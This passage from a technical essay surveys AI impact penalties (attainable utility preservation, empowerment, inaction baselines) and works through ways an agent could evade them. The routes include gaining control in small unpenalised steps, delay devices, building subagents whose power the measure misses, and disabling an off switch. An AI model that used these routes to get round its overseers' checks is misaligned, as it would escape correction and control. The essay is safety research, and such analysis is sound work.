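λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no-op)| / Q_R(s, no-op).

An agent can't get better at pursuing R while its attainable utility for R stays the same, so the trick with the machine no longer works. But the agent is really trying to maximise the penalised reward, R_AUP, and might still become better at that. Turner answered this with an inequality:

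V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s),

where V is the best return that any policy could achieve from state s for the reward in question. The inequality holds because R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative. If the penalty keeps V_R low, V_AUP has to be low too.

This sets a ceiling but allows gains below it. Suppose V_R is 10 and V_AUP is 4. A change that raised V_AUP to 9 and left V_R at 10 would satisfy the inequality and incur no penalty. Turner noted this possibility but didn't think it was a serious problem.

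The limitation is more serious for self-improvement, because both sides of the inequality are optimal values. An agent that plans badly might achieve a return of 3 for R when the best possible is 10. If it learned to plan better and achieved 9, neither V_R nor V_AUP would change. Turner's argument assumes an agent that can compute optimal policies instantly, and such an agent cannot get better at planning.

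Using only R also removes the distinction between general and narrow improvements that made the 2018 argument attractive. The penalty now depends only on how an improvement affects R, so a better way to bend wire could incur as large a penalty as a general-purpose invention.

Turner then refined the penalty. The new version ignores immediate reward, counts only gains, and divides them by what the agent would lose by waiting for one step:

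λ × max(V_R after a − V_R after no-op, 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, no-op)).

In the key-card world, let R be 1 for every step that ends in the vault, with γ = 0.9. If the agent takes the card in the office, V_R rises to 9, and if it waits, V_R stays at 8.1. Waiting would reduce its discounted return by 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81, so the refined penalty is 0.9/0.81 × λ, or 1.11λ. The simpler version gives 0.11λ. At γ = 0.996, the refined penalty is still about λ, while the simpler one is close to zero. The refinement therefore prevents the penalty from disappearing just because the agent could make the same gain one step later. It still can't penalize better planning, because better planning doesn't change V_R.

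Turner tested the refined version in Correction, the grid world with an off switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas under the original learned version it did so at any λ up to 1. This is useful evidence about shutdown, but the agent in that world had no way to improve itself.

### Temporary improvements and faster machines

An agent might rent a powerful computer for an hour, use it to make a plan, and then return it. A penalty calculated only after the agent had completed the plan could miss this improvement. The 2018 formula uses the larger of two penalties, one calculated immediately after the action and the other after the agent has completed its plan. Turner gave temporary self-improvement as a reason for this. The planning version in the later experiments compares outcomes only after nine simulated steps, so it could miss an improvement that had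 ended by then.

Even the immediate penalty doesn't measure how much the computer helps the agent think. The penalty would include an ideal planner's ability to send messages or earn money with the computer, but such a planner would gain nothing from using the computer to plan.

Turner recognised that an agent might also avoid the penalty through an improvement that works only while it pursues its penalised goal. A planning program limited in this way wouldn't raise any auxiliary value. He suggested adding a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't increase the agent's best possible score for its original, unpenalised goal compared with doing nothing. An ideal planner doesn't need a planning program, so this check might block self-improvement that the main penalty misses. It would also block harmless calculations on an outside computer, and Turner acknowledged that it might be too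 strict.

If an agent moves its program to a faster machine, the effect on its score depends on how it uses the extra speed. On the open grid from the discussion of empowerment, an agent that can take five steps in the time it used to take one has 5.93 bits of empowerment over that period instead of 2.32. If it still takes one step but thinks longer about where to go, it still has 2.32 bits. If the original program keeps running alongside the copy, it has also created a second agent, whose abilities the penalty may not count.

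An impact limit could still restrain the faster agent if it covered all of the agent's later actions. Turner imagined an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware and expected its impact budget to stay about the same. He thought the agent might still make several times as many paperclips, because it would find more efficient ways to use the budget. Better planning can also help an agent find loopholes in the penalty, such as the machine that restricted its ability to survive.

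### How much observations change an agent

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by David Abel and colleagues, defines a separate quantity, plasticity, for influence in the other direction:

plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A),

where I(O → A) is the directed information from the agent's observations to its later actions. An agent that always does the same thing has a plasticity of 0, as does one that acts completely at random. In any particular environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If two people play poker, one player's influence on the other is also the other's responsiveness to that player.

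An agent's empowerment and plasticity limit each other. Over the same period in a given environment, their sum can't exceed a maximum set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn from it but can't control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything new from it. An agent can still alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

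Plasticity detects some kinds of self-improvement that empowerment misses. Suppose the agent at the keypad reads the code on a note, and all 10,000 codes are equally likely. If it types what it reads, the observation determines its action, so its plasticity is 13.3 bits, while its objective empowerment stays at 1 bit. But if it calculates the code from facts it already has, it observes nothing new during the calculation, so its plasticity over that period is 0. Plasticity is also 0 in any fully deterministic environment, because the same actions couldn't have led to different observations.

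Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect an agent's internal state instead of its actions. This could detect learning before it changed behaviour. Measured plasticity also depends on the period considered, as Hadi explains in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk by Abel. A language model can be highly plastic within one conversation, because its output depends on what it has just read, but its plasticity over weeks would be 0 if its weights didn't change.

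Hadi objected that both quantities leave out the internal model an agent uses to simulate the results of its actions before taking them. He suggested that the capacity of this model should limit the agent's empowerment, and Abel agreed. If researchers could measure that limit, they might detect the improvements in planning that the current measures miss.

Penalising plasticity itself would be a poor substitute, because an agent can only follow a new instruction, correct a mistake or stop when told to if its observations can change its actions.

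## What a change is measured against

A measure can respond to every gain in an agent's power and still give a poor penalty, because the penalty also depends on the situation it uses for comparison. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an impact penalty as a way to keep the world similar, in some respects, to a "baseline world". Results in Turner and colleagues' five grid worlds suggested that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of measure.

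Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, discusses the three usual baselines. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna's name on the forum where she posted it.) They are:

- the starting state, in which the agent began
- initial inaction, the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start
- stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action

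Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the stepwise inaction baseline. In Krakovna's account, a baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for changes it didn't cause. None of the three baselines describes what ought to happen.

### Three ways to go wrong

In Sushi, the grid world where a person is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt, a starting-state baseline penalises the agent when the dish is gone, even though the person ate it. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish away first, which is interference. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports this behaviour for both relative reachability and attainable utility. A simpler penalty, based on whether the agent can return to the starting state, didn't cause interference, but only because the agent could never return, so the penalty was always at its maximum.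 Both inaction baselines avoid the problem in Sushi, because the person eats the dish in the baseline too.

Measuring change against initial inaction can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a one-time reward of 1 for taking a vase off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen and broken, so the intact vase counts as a change and is penalized at every step. If the penalty is 0.05 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties for leaving the vase intact forever add up to 0.5. The agent can keep nearly the whole reward by immediately putting the vase back on the belt.

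Stepwise inaction fails when harm is delayed. Suppose a vase is on a table and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays there. The agent puts the vase on a belt that will drop it in three steps. If it had waited, it could have attained an auxiliary reward of 10. It can still attain 9 by putting the vase straight back, so the penalty is 1. The agent then does nothing, and the vase breaks. Because doing nothing is also the baseline, the agent incurs no further penalty, so its total penalty is 1 for destroying something worth 10.

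Krakovna illustrates the problem with a vase dropped from a tall building. By the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome. If the agent had no way to catch the vase, a measure of attainable goals would detect this loss immediately. The belt is a harder case because the agent could still save the vase but doesn't.

### Simulating inaction

The planning version of AUP uses an inaction rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing for several steps after the action and compares the result with doing nothing from the start. With a five-step rollout, the vase ends up broken if the agent puts it on the belt and stays on the table if the agent does nothing, so the penalty for that action rises from 1 to 10.

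This requires a model that can predict the effect of waiting in any state, which an agent that learns only by trial and error doesn't have. It also adds ten simulated steps for every action the agent considers, and it would still miss a vase that fell on the sixth step. A longer rollout catches more, but it takes more computation and gives small errors in the model more time to grow.

Rollouts also make it more important that doing nothing is safe. A critic of Turner's 2018 proposal gave the example of a car on a motorway. The car crashes if the agent stops steering, so the agent is penalized for keeping it on the road. The worse the crash would be, the larger the penalty for preventing it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.2 for each bystander it avoids hitting. It steers past four bystanders, for a total penalty of 0.8, but with six it scores higher by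 letting the car crash, because the penalty of 1.2 for avoiding them exceeds the reward.

Turner had suggested letting the agent start the whole journey with one action, switching on an automatic driver. The critic replied that judging a whole journey as one action gives the agent less information about which part caused the penalty. The critic added that designers can't always predict when doing nothing will become dangerous. Turner answered that doing nothing seems fine for an agent that just sits in a laboratory. He thought the problem looked easy to avoid in general, but said he could be wrong.

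### When an agent should undo what it did

A rollout penalises an agent for setting harm in motion but doesn't give it a reason to stop the harm afterwards. In Krakovna's example, an agent accelerates towards its destination, and the car then keeps moving by default towards a red light and a pedestrian. The rollout penalises the agent for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is part of the baseline. Suppose a two-sided penalty assigns 10 points to a change in whether the pedestrian is hit. The total penalty is then 10 if the agent drives on and 20 if it brakes, because braking changes the default outcome a second time. Initial inaction compares each outcome with a parked car, so the agent gets a penalty of 10 if it drives on and none for the pedestrian if it brakes.

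The same difference between baselines affects whether an agent gives up power. Suppose the agent in the key-card world starts in the office, takes the card and stays there. With two-sided relative reachability and γ = 0.9, the penalty for the difference between having the card and not having it is 0.092. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs this penalty once when it takes the card and again if it hangs the card up, but not while it holds the card. Under initial inaction, it incurs the penalty at every step while it holds the card, for a total of 0.92 if it never returns the card but only 0.25 if it waits for two steps and then returns it. Stepwise inaction therefore discourages an agent from giving up power it has gained, while initial inaction encourages it to do so.

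Krakovna concludes that offsetting is sometimes desirable, depending on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it afterward, but one whose task is to rescue a vase shouldn't then break it. She therefore recommends initial inaction as the baseline, together with a reward that continues for as long as the task remains done. If the agent earned 1 for every step the vase was intact, it would lose far more by breaking the vase than the 0.05 it would save.

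For tasks whose only reward comes at the end, she suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the agent would be compared with one that had saved the vase and then done nothing, so putting the vase back would no longer reduce the penalty. This hybrid needs rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch harm that hasn't happened yet.

Initial inaction also has a technical disadvantage. Standard learning methods work best with the Markov property, which here means that the penalty depends on the agent's present situation and not on how it got there. Stepwise inaction has this property, but computing the penalty under initial inaction also requires knowing how much time has passed. One remedy is to use a random moment from a simulation of the agent never acting as the baseline. This requires only a model of what happens when the agent waits. Another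 is to compute a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole plan and comparing it with inaction, which requires a complete model of the environment.

Her solution depends on a reward that includes everything good about completing the task, but people wanted impact penalties partly because rewards are often wrong. Interference can also return if people react to what the agent does. A comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* (clinginess is another name for interference) gives the example of an agent that deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Under the initial inaction baseline, everything people do afterwards counts as a change, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them.

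Another reader of Krakovna's post suggested comparing each outcome with the current state, since killing a pedestrian changes more than braking does. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that can stay on would lose almost all its attainable utility by letting someone switch it off.

### A long plan in small steps

A commenter on the 2018 proposal described an agent that could seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps. If seizing control is also the best first move for every auxiliary goal, the agent's attainable utilities include the benefits of control from the start, because they are calculated as if the agent will pursue each goal as well as it can. Compared with waiting, each step only brings control one step closer.

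Let the auxiliary reward be a single payment of 1 once the agent has control. With γ = 0.996, the first step of the plan leaves an attainable utility of 0.670, and waiting leaves 0.667, so the penalty is 0.003. If the agent could seize control in one step and would otherwise lose the chance forever, the penalty would be 0.996. The totals for other discount factors are:

| γ | Penalty for the first step | Sum over 100 steps | Sum after AUP's scaling |
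|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | 0.90 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0037 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| 0.996 | 0.0027 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The commenter also found a way to remove even these small penalties. The agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it waits at some point during the next 100 steps. If it follows the plan without waiting, it takes 100 steps, and the device then delays it by one more. If it waits once, it takes 100 steps plus the wait. It gains control after 101 steps either way, so no step of the plan has any penalty.

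Turner called this clever and agreed that it would get past the immediate penalty. But his formula also includes a long-term penalty, calculated as if the agent stops partway through the plan and waits out the rest of the period. The agent then waits whether or not it takes the next step, so the device never delays it and the one-step difference returns. Turner also expected his check on actions that don't help the agent's own goal to rule out building the device. The commenter objected that this check would also block useful work. If the best way to make paperclips is to seize control first, the first of five actions needed to make one paperclip doesn't help either.

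Turner's other argument was that the penalties add up. Moving one step closer to every goal should be a large change compared with making a paperclip, which sets the unit of impact. If a paperclip changed attainable utility by 0.0001, the 100 steps in the example with γ = 0.996 would use about 3,300 units, and a small budget would stop the plan early. The commenter replied that ordinary movements can also take the agent one step closer to most goals or one step further from them. In the key-card world, walking to the hall has nearly the same penalty as taking the card. A budget that allowed 100 such moves would also allow the takeover.

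Changing the discount factor doesn't solve this. At γ = 0.9, the scaled penalty for the whole plan rises to 11.1, but 100 steps that move away from the same goals would add up to 10. Raising γ makes both totals smaller. Before scaling, the plan's penalties sum to the increase in attainable utility from start to finish, so the total leaves out any power the agent already had at the start, according to the measure.

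Turner's refined penalty of 2020, which divides each gain by what the agent loses by waiting, doesn't shrink in this way. A critic calculated that in a deterministic world where reward depends only on the state, every step of the optimal plan has a penalty of λ/γ. A 100-step takeover would be penalized about 100λ in total, but so would any other 100-step plan that was optimal for the agent's task, whether or not it involved gaining power.

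### Gaining power compared with what?

Turner has made the more general point that if an agent carries out the best plan in a predictable world, it in a sense always had the power it ends up with, and the only change is that people notice. To measure a gain in power, the penalty has to compare the agent with something less capable.

He suggested a step in this direction in a comment on Krakovna's post. Designers could train a "dumber" policy that behaves normally and use its actions as the baseline instead of doing nothing. This might help with the car, since an ordinary driver would keep it on the road. It wouldn't be enough for the 100-step plan, because attainable utility would still be calculated as if the agent started seizing control immediately after the comparison. Designers would also have to calculate attainable utility for a weaker planner, and the measure would then ignore anything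 only the real agent had worked out.

Another early critic doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do useful work. The problems with baselines support this doubt. An agent should leave the sushi alone, which preserves the default outcome, and deflect the asteroid, which changes it, but a baseline does not reflect whether the default is good. When a reader asked whether the measure could assign a value to the baseline, Krakovna replied that this usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

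### The same baselines with empowerment

Replacing attainable utility with empowerment would leave most of these problems in place. Suppose the agent in the key-card world starts in the hall, can sense only which room it is in, and has four steps. If the clerk takes the card away for good, the agent's empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1. A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the lost 0.58 bits, which gives it a reason to stop the clerk. Under an initial-inaction baseline, an agent whose task is to reopen a blocked corridor could reduce its penalty by blocking the corridor again. Under a stepwise-inaction baseline, the key-card agent could put the card on a belt leading to a shredder with little or no penalty, as long as it could still retrieve the card at first. The no-op in the car is also dangerous whichever measure is used.

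The penalty that Amodei and colleagues discussed counts every bit of the agent's empowerment, which amounts to comparing the agent with one that has no control. An inaction baseline can remove the incentive to break the vase, but it can't correct the scores for the written record and the million-homes button.

Whether a penalty detects power gained in small steps depends on the horizon as well as the baseline. Suppose control would let the agent choose among 1,024 outcomes instead of 4, or 10 bits instead of 2. With a 200-step horizon, the agent already scores 10 bits before it starts, and no step of the 100-step plan changes its score. With a ten-step horizon, it scores 2 bits until control is within ten steps, and the step that brings it within range is penalized by 8 bits. A short horizon can therefore detect a gain that attainable utility spreads thinly over the whole plan, but it will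 miss any power that takes the agent more than ten steps to use.

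## Power held by a second agent

An agent can achieve far more without changing its own abilities if it builds a second agent to do the work. In a 2020 forum post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Stuart Armstrong raised this as an objection to attainable utility preservation (AUP). He calls the second agent a subagent and penalties like AUP "indexical", because they refer to one particular agent and limit what that agent could do.

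The objection is theoretical. Armstrong worked it out in small invented worlds, without training any agents.

### A corridor with teleporters

A robot stands in a very long corridor and earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end. It can move one square in any direction, wait, or handle anything in the eight squares around it. Every three squares there is an alcove with a teleporter. Once the robot reaches one, it can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

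To discourage this, the designers add one auxiliary reward, worth Ω, for being on a red button that no robot can reach on foot. A robot that wanted this reward would need k moves to reach the nearest teleporter and one more to jump, so its attainable utility is Ωγ^(k+1). Suppose Ω = 100, γ = 0.9 and the robot starts two moves from a teleporter:

| Moves to the nearest teleporter | Attainable utility | Penalty for moving there from two moves away |
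|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 65.61 | 7.29 |

The distant blue button is worth less than either penalty, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from some teleporter, and presses the button without gaining the power to teleport. The penalty works here partly because of the layout. If there were teleporters only at the two ends, a large enough Ω would keep the robot from setting off.

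### Building the second robot

Suppose the parts for a second robot are nearby. The first robot can assemble them in a neighbouring square while staying two moves from a teleporter. Its quickest route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter and jump, so its attainable utility stays at 72.9 and building the second robot incurs no penalty.

Once the second robot is finished, the first one does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. The second robot walks to the teleporter and uses it to reach the blue button. If the first robot must itself be on the button to earn the reward, the second can carry it there.

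The second robot needs three turns to reach the button, so building it is faster whenever the agent would need over three turns more to walk there than to build. If walking takes 40 turns and building takes 10, the reward keeps 25% of its value after discounting if the agent builds and 1.5% if it walks, which gives the agent a positive reason to build the subagent.

Penalizing only gains in attainable utility doesn't help, because the second robot can then take the first one apart, which reduces the first robot's attainable utility and so incurs no penalty. If losses are penalized too, the second robot can commit to jumping to the red button within two turns whenever the first one asks. Asking takes one turn, so the first robot could still obtain the red-button reward in three turns, as before. It never asks, but its attainable utility stays at 72.9 even if it can no longer walk, because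 the calculation depends only on whether it could ask.

In a later post, Armstrong extended the argument to any list of auxiliary rewards. Attainable utility assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward, so the first agent can program the subagent to check whether this is happening. If it is, the subagent dismantles itself, or helps or hinders the first agent just enough to leave the attainable utility unchanged. Otherwise, it does whatever the first agent built it to do. The penalty calculation always assumes the first case, but the second is what actually happens. A longer list of rewards offers little extra protection, because the first agent can begin the best plan for only one of them at a time.

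The agent has to design the program before it finishes the robot, because a completed robot awaiting instructions would raise the agent's attainable utility. The agent could order such a robot to pursue any of the auxiliary rewards. One reader also saw a risk of circularity, since each agent's best plan depends on what the other does. Armstrong replied that the first agent knows the program it wrote for the subagent and could let the subagent read the first agent's program.

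### Other baselines and simulated inaction

The planning version of AUP simulates several steps of waiting before it compares the results. Armstrong considered simulations of any fixed policy. If the policy includes any action other than waiting, the subagent can behave harmlessly for as long as the first agent follows it. In reality the first agent waits, so the subagent can tell that it is free to act. But if the simulated policy is to wait, the subagent can't distinguish the simulation from reality, and the comparison then works like the initial inaction baseline.

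The initial inaction baseline is harder to evade, and Armstrong used a second world to show how much it helps. In this world, the robot starts eight moves from the red button, which gives a reward of 1, so its attainable utility is 0.43 with γ = 0.9. If the penalty counts only gains, the robot must stay at least eight moves from the red button and take a 28-move detour to the blue one.

A subagent can take the direct route in nine moves. This brings it within one move of the red button, but the first robot cannot make it turn toward the button, so the first robot's attainable utility is still 0.43. Using the subagent is quicker than taking the detour as long as building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

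However, the first robot has to give up control of the subagent. If it could shout an order for the subagent to turn, its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The subagent also can't cross the red button, because the first robot could then earn the auxiliary reward by waiting. The penalty still restricts what happens to the auxiliary reward, but it no longer restricts how easily the two robots could change it.

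Adding the subagent's own abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder that rolls past the red button along the same route as the subagent. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn. A subagent with a fixed program can't decide to turn either, so the definition would have to include a criterion for counting the subagent's abilities but not the boulder's.

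A penalty on losses works better under initial inaction. If the first robot gives away its only legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent will obey its orders. Two agents that cooperate fully can do at least as much as one agent whose partner follows a fixed program. A lower limit on the first agent's power therefore also applies to the pair, but an upper limit doesn't, and a designer worried about power needs the upper limit.

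Armstrong's conclusions about whether a subagent defeats each penalty were:

| Penalty | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a long list of facts about the world | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, losses only | yes | no |
| AUP | yes | mostly |

The first row is an older proposal by Armstrong that doesn't mention the agent's abilities. It still fails under stepwise inaction, because that baseline refers to the agent's last action. Once the agent only waits, everything the subagent does also happens in the baseline. Krakovna wondered whether the baseline was the whole problem, and expected AUP to be safe with initial inaction. The red-button example suggests otherwise, at least for gains in power.

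### Turner's reply and the newsletter's doubt

Turner welcomed the argument in a comment on Armstrong's post, writing that an agent can make the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power. He called solving this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power properly, and saw the problem as a design flaw in the measure rather than another case of human values being hard to specify.

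His version of AUP that uses the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward was partly meant to fix this. A subagent that kept the first agent from getting better at earning that reward would seem to defeat the purpose of building one. Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build. If the agent finishes it on time, the subagent holds everything up for one turn and then pursues the reward. If the agent finishes it a turn late, the subagent starts immediately. The reward arrives at the same time in both cases, so continuing to build never looks better than pausing. The delaying device in the 100-step plan works the same way. Once the subagent exists, the agent waits and the penalty disappears.

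Armstrong concluded that subagents are only a clear example of a wider problem, that an agent can restrict its own future actions. In his second world, a robot that disabled its own steering could go straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards it. Turner basically agreed, but doubted that the problem would doom AUP, since design changes had dealt with earlier objections. But this problem had survived all his improvements, which he took as some evidence that it was harder.

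In the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, the reviewer Flo questioned whether an agent could build a strong subagent without changing its own attainable utility. Flo asked how free the subagent would be if it had to keep the first agent's attainable utility constant. For example, weakening the first agent should incur a large penalty unless the change was reversible.

The second doubt is that the penalty might be high enough to stop the agent from building a powerful general subagent. If an agent can build subagents, its attainable utility for a goal may depend mainly on how easily it can build one for that goal. A simple subagent that serves one auxiliary reward may be easier to build than a general one. If the agent builds the general one, it might lose the chance to build any of the simple ones and be penalized for those losses.

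Armstrong replied that the subagent makes no separate commitment. It shares the first agent's goal, including the penalty, which still refers to the first agent. The subagent can therefore become powerful itself and adjust the first agent's abilities as needed. Under stepwise inaction, the subagent in his later construction needs to respond to the first agent only on its first turn.

This answers the first doubt better than the second. If building the subagent uses up scarce parts, the subagent has to be able to make up for the loss, whichever auxiliary reward the first agent might pursue. Armstrong acknowledged this, but he expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations because nobody had proved it impossible. This argument is much weaker than his worked examples. The scarcity of parts might well stop an agent of modest ability, but designers can't rely on it to stop a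 very capable one.

### Making the second agent inherit the restrictions

A more recent proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026), restricts the subagent directly. It gives an agent five objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The objectives are weighted so that the safety objectives take precedence over the task. The agent also has a "spawn" action, which starts a new process with its own code, weights or prompt, and the description of the world includes every active subagent.

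An agent counts as corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, only if all its subagents are corrigible too. In Nayebi's theorem about agents that act over many steps, an agent that creates a subagent passes on its own values by definition. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives and how well it plans.

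The guarantee covers subagents the agent creates through the spawn action. Armstrong's robot built its subagent with its arms and some spare parts, and a software agent might start a program with an ordinary command that nobody had labelled as spawning. Nayebi's agent is supposed to wait for a person's approval before it acts, which helps if the person can recognise what it is building. The low-impact objective would add little protection because it uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

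Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. Designers who inspect each new agent instead of requiring it to inherit the right values can feasibly check a limited number of steps, but a subagent could wait until the inspection is over to violate the conditions.

The inherited penalty also has to refer to the right agent. Armstrong's subagent inherited the first agent's whole goal, including the penalty, but escaped the penalty because it still referred to the first agent. Making each copy's penalty refer to that copy would not limit the copies' combined impact. A hundred copies, each within an impact budget of one unit, could together have an impact of about a hundred units, so they would need to share a single budget.

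### The same test for empowerment and reachability

Empowerment, which Armstrong's posts don't discuss, has a similar weakness because its channel starts with one agent's actions. If the first robot in the corridor can't influence the second after releasing it, the second ends up in the same place whatever the first does. The second robot's ability to teleport therefore adds nothing to the first robot's empowerment.

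Releasing the subagent may even look like a loss of power. Suppose the first robot could give it any of 1,024 programs, each with a different result. With a long enough horizon, this choice alone gives the robot 10 bits of empowerment, which it loses once it fixes the program and releases the subagent. The release would therefore reduce a penalty on every bit of empowerment and would not trigger a penalty on gains.

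A two-sided penalty would register the loss, but the subagent could replace the missing bits by leaving the first robot a panel of ten useless switches and enough time to set them. This is easier than evading AUP, because the subagent has to restore only one number rather than a separate value for each auxiliary reward. Effective empowerment would be no better at detecting the subagent's power, because it is zero for an agent that always waits.

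For relative reachability, the result depends on whether the penalty counts only losses or also gains. Suppose a subagent breaks a vase. In the initial inaction baseline, the vase would still be whole, so the first agent incurs a penalty for every intact-vase state it can no longer reach, no matter who broke the vase. Under stepwise inaction, the first agent is waiting when the vase breaks, so it incurs no penalty. Armstrong's analysis implies that a version that also counted gains would have the same trouble with subagents as AUP.

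Under the initial inaction baseline, the losses-only penalty can discourage damage by a subagent, but it does not penalize gains in power by either the subagent or the first agent.

### Would measuring people's options help?

A measure of people's options doesn't have to mention the agent. In the key-card world, the clerk loses the same amount of empowerment whether the agent or a subagent takes the card. The subagent's promise to help the first agent has no practical effect, because the first agent never asks for help. But if the subagent reliably opens the vault whenever the clerk asks, she has a real option.

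But the option is real only if the clerk knows how to use it. A subagent could lock the vault and open it for anyone who typed a particular ten-digit number. Empowerment calculated on the true channel would count the vault as available to the clerk even if she didn't know the number. Heitzig and Potham's measure is less vulnerable to this error, as long as its model of people is accurate.

The choice of baseline can also let the agent avoid the penalty by using a subagent. Suppose the agent builds a subagent that waits for five turns before taking the card. If the penalty covers only the clerk's next four steps, the agent isn't penalized for building the subagent. After that the agent only waits, so a stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalize the later theft either. An initial inaction baseline would detect the loss, as would an objective of simply keeping people's power high over a long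 enough period.

A harder problem affects the stricter standard from the paper on advice channels, which counts only what people can secure no matter what the AI does. Suppose a subagent holds the card and currently opens the door for the clerk. If the calculation assumes the worst behaviour from the first agent but treats the subagent as a fixed part of the building, the clerk's power is 1.39 bits. If it assumes the worst from the subagent too, her power is 0.86 bits. To get the lower figure, the designers must know that the subagent is an agent that might stop cooperating, so they again need a way to distinguish a subagent from an inanimate object such as a boulder.
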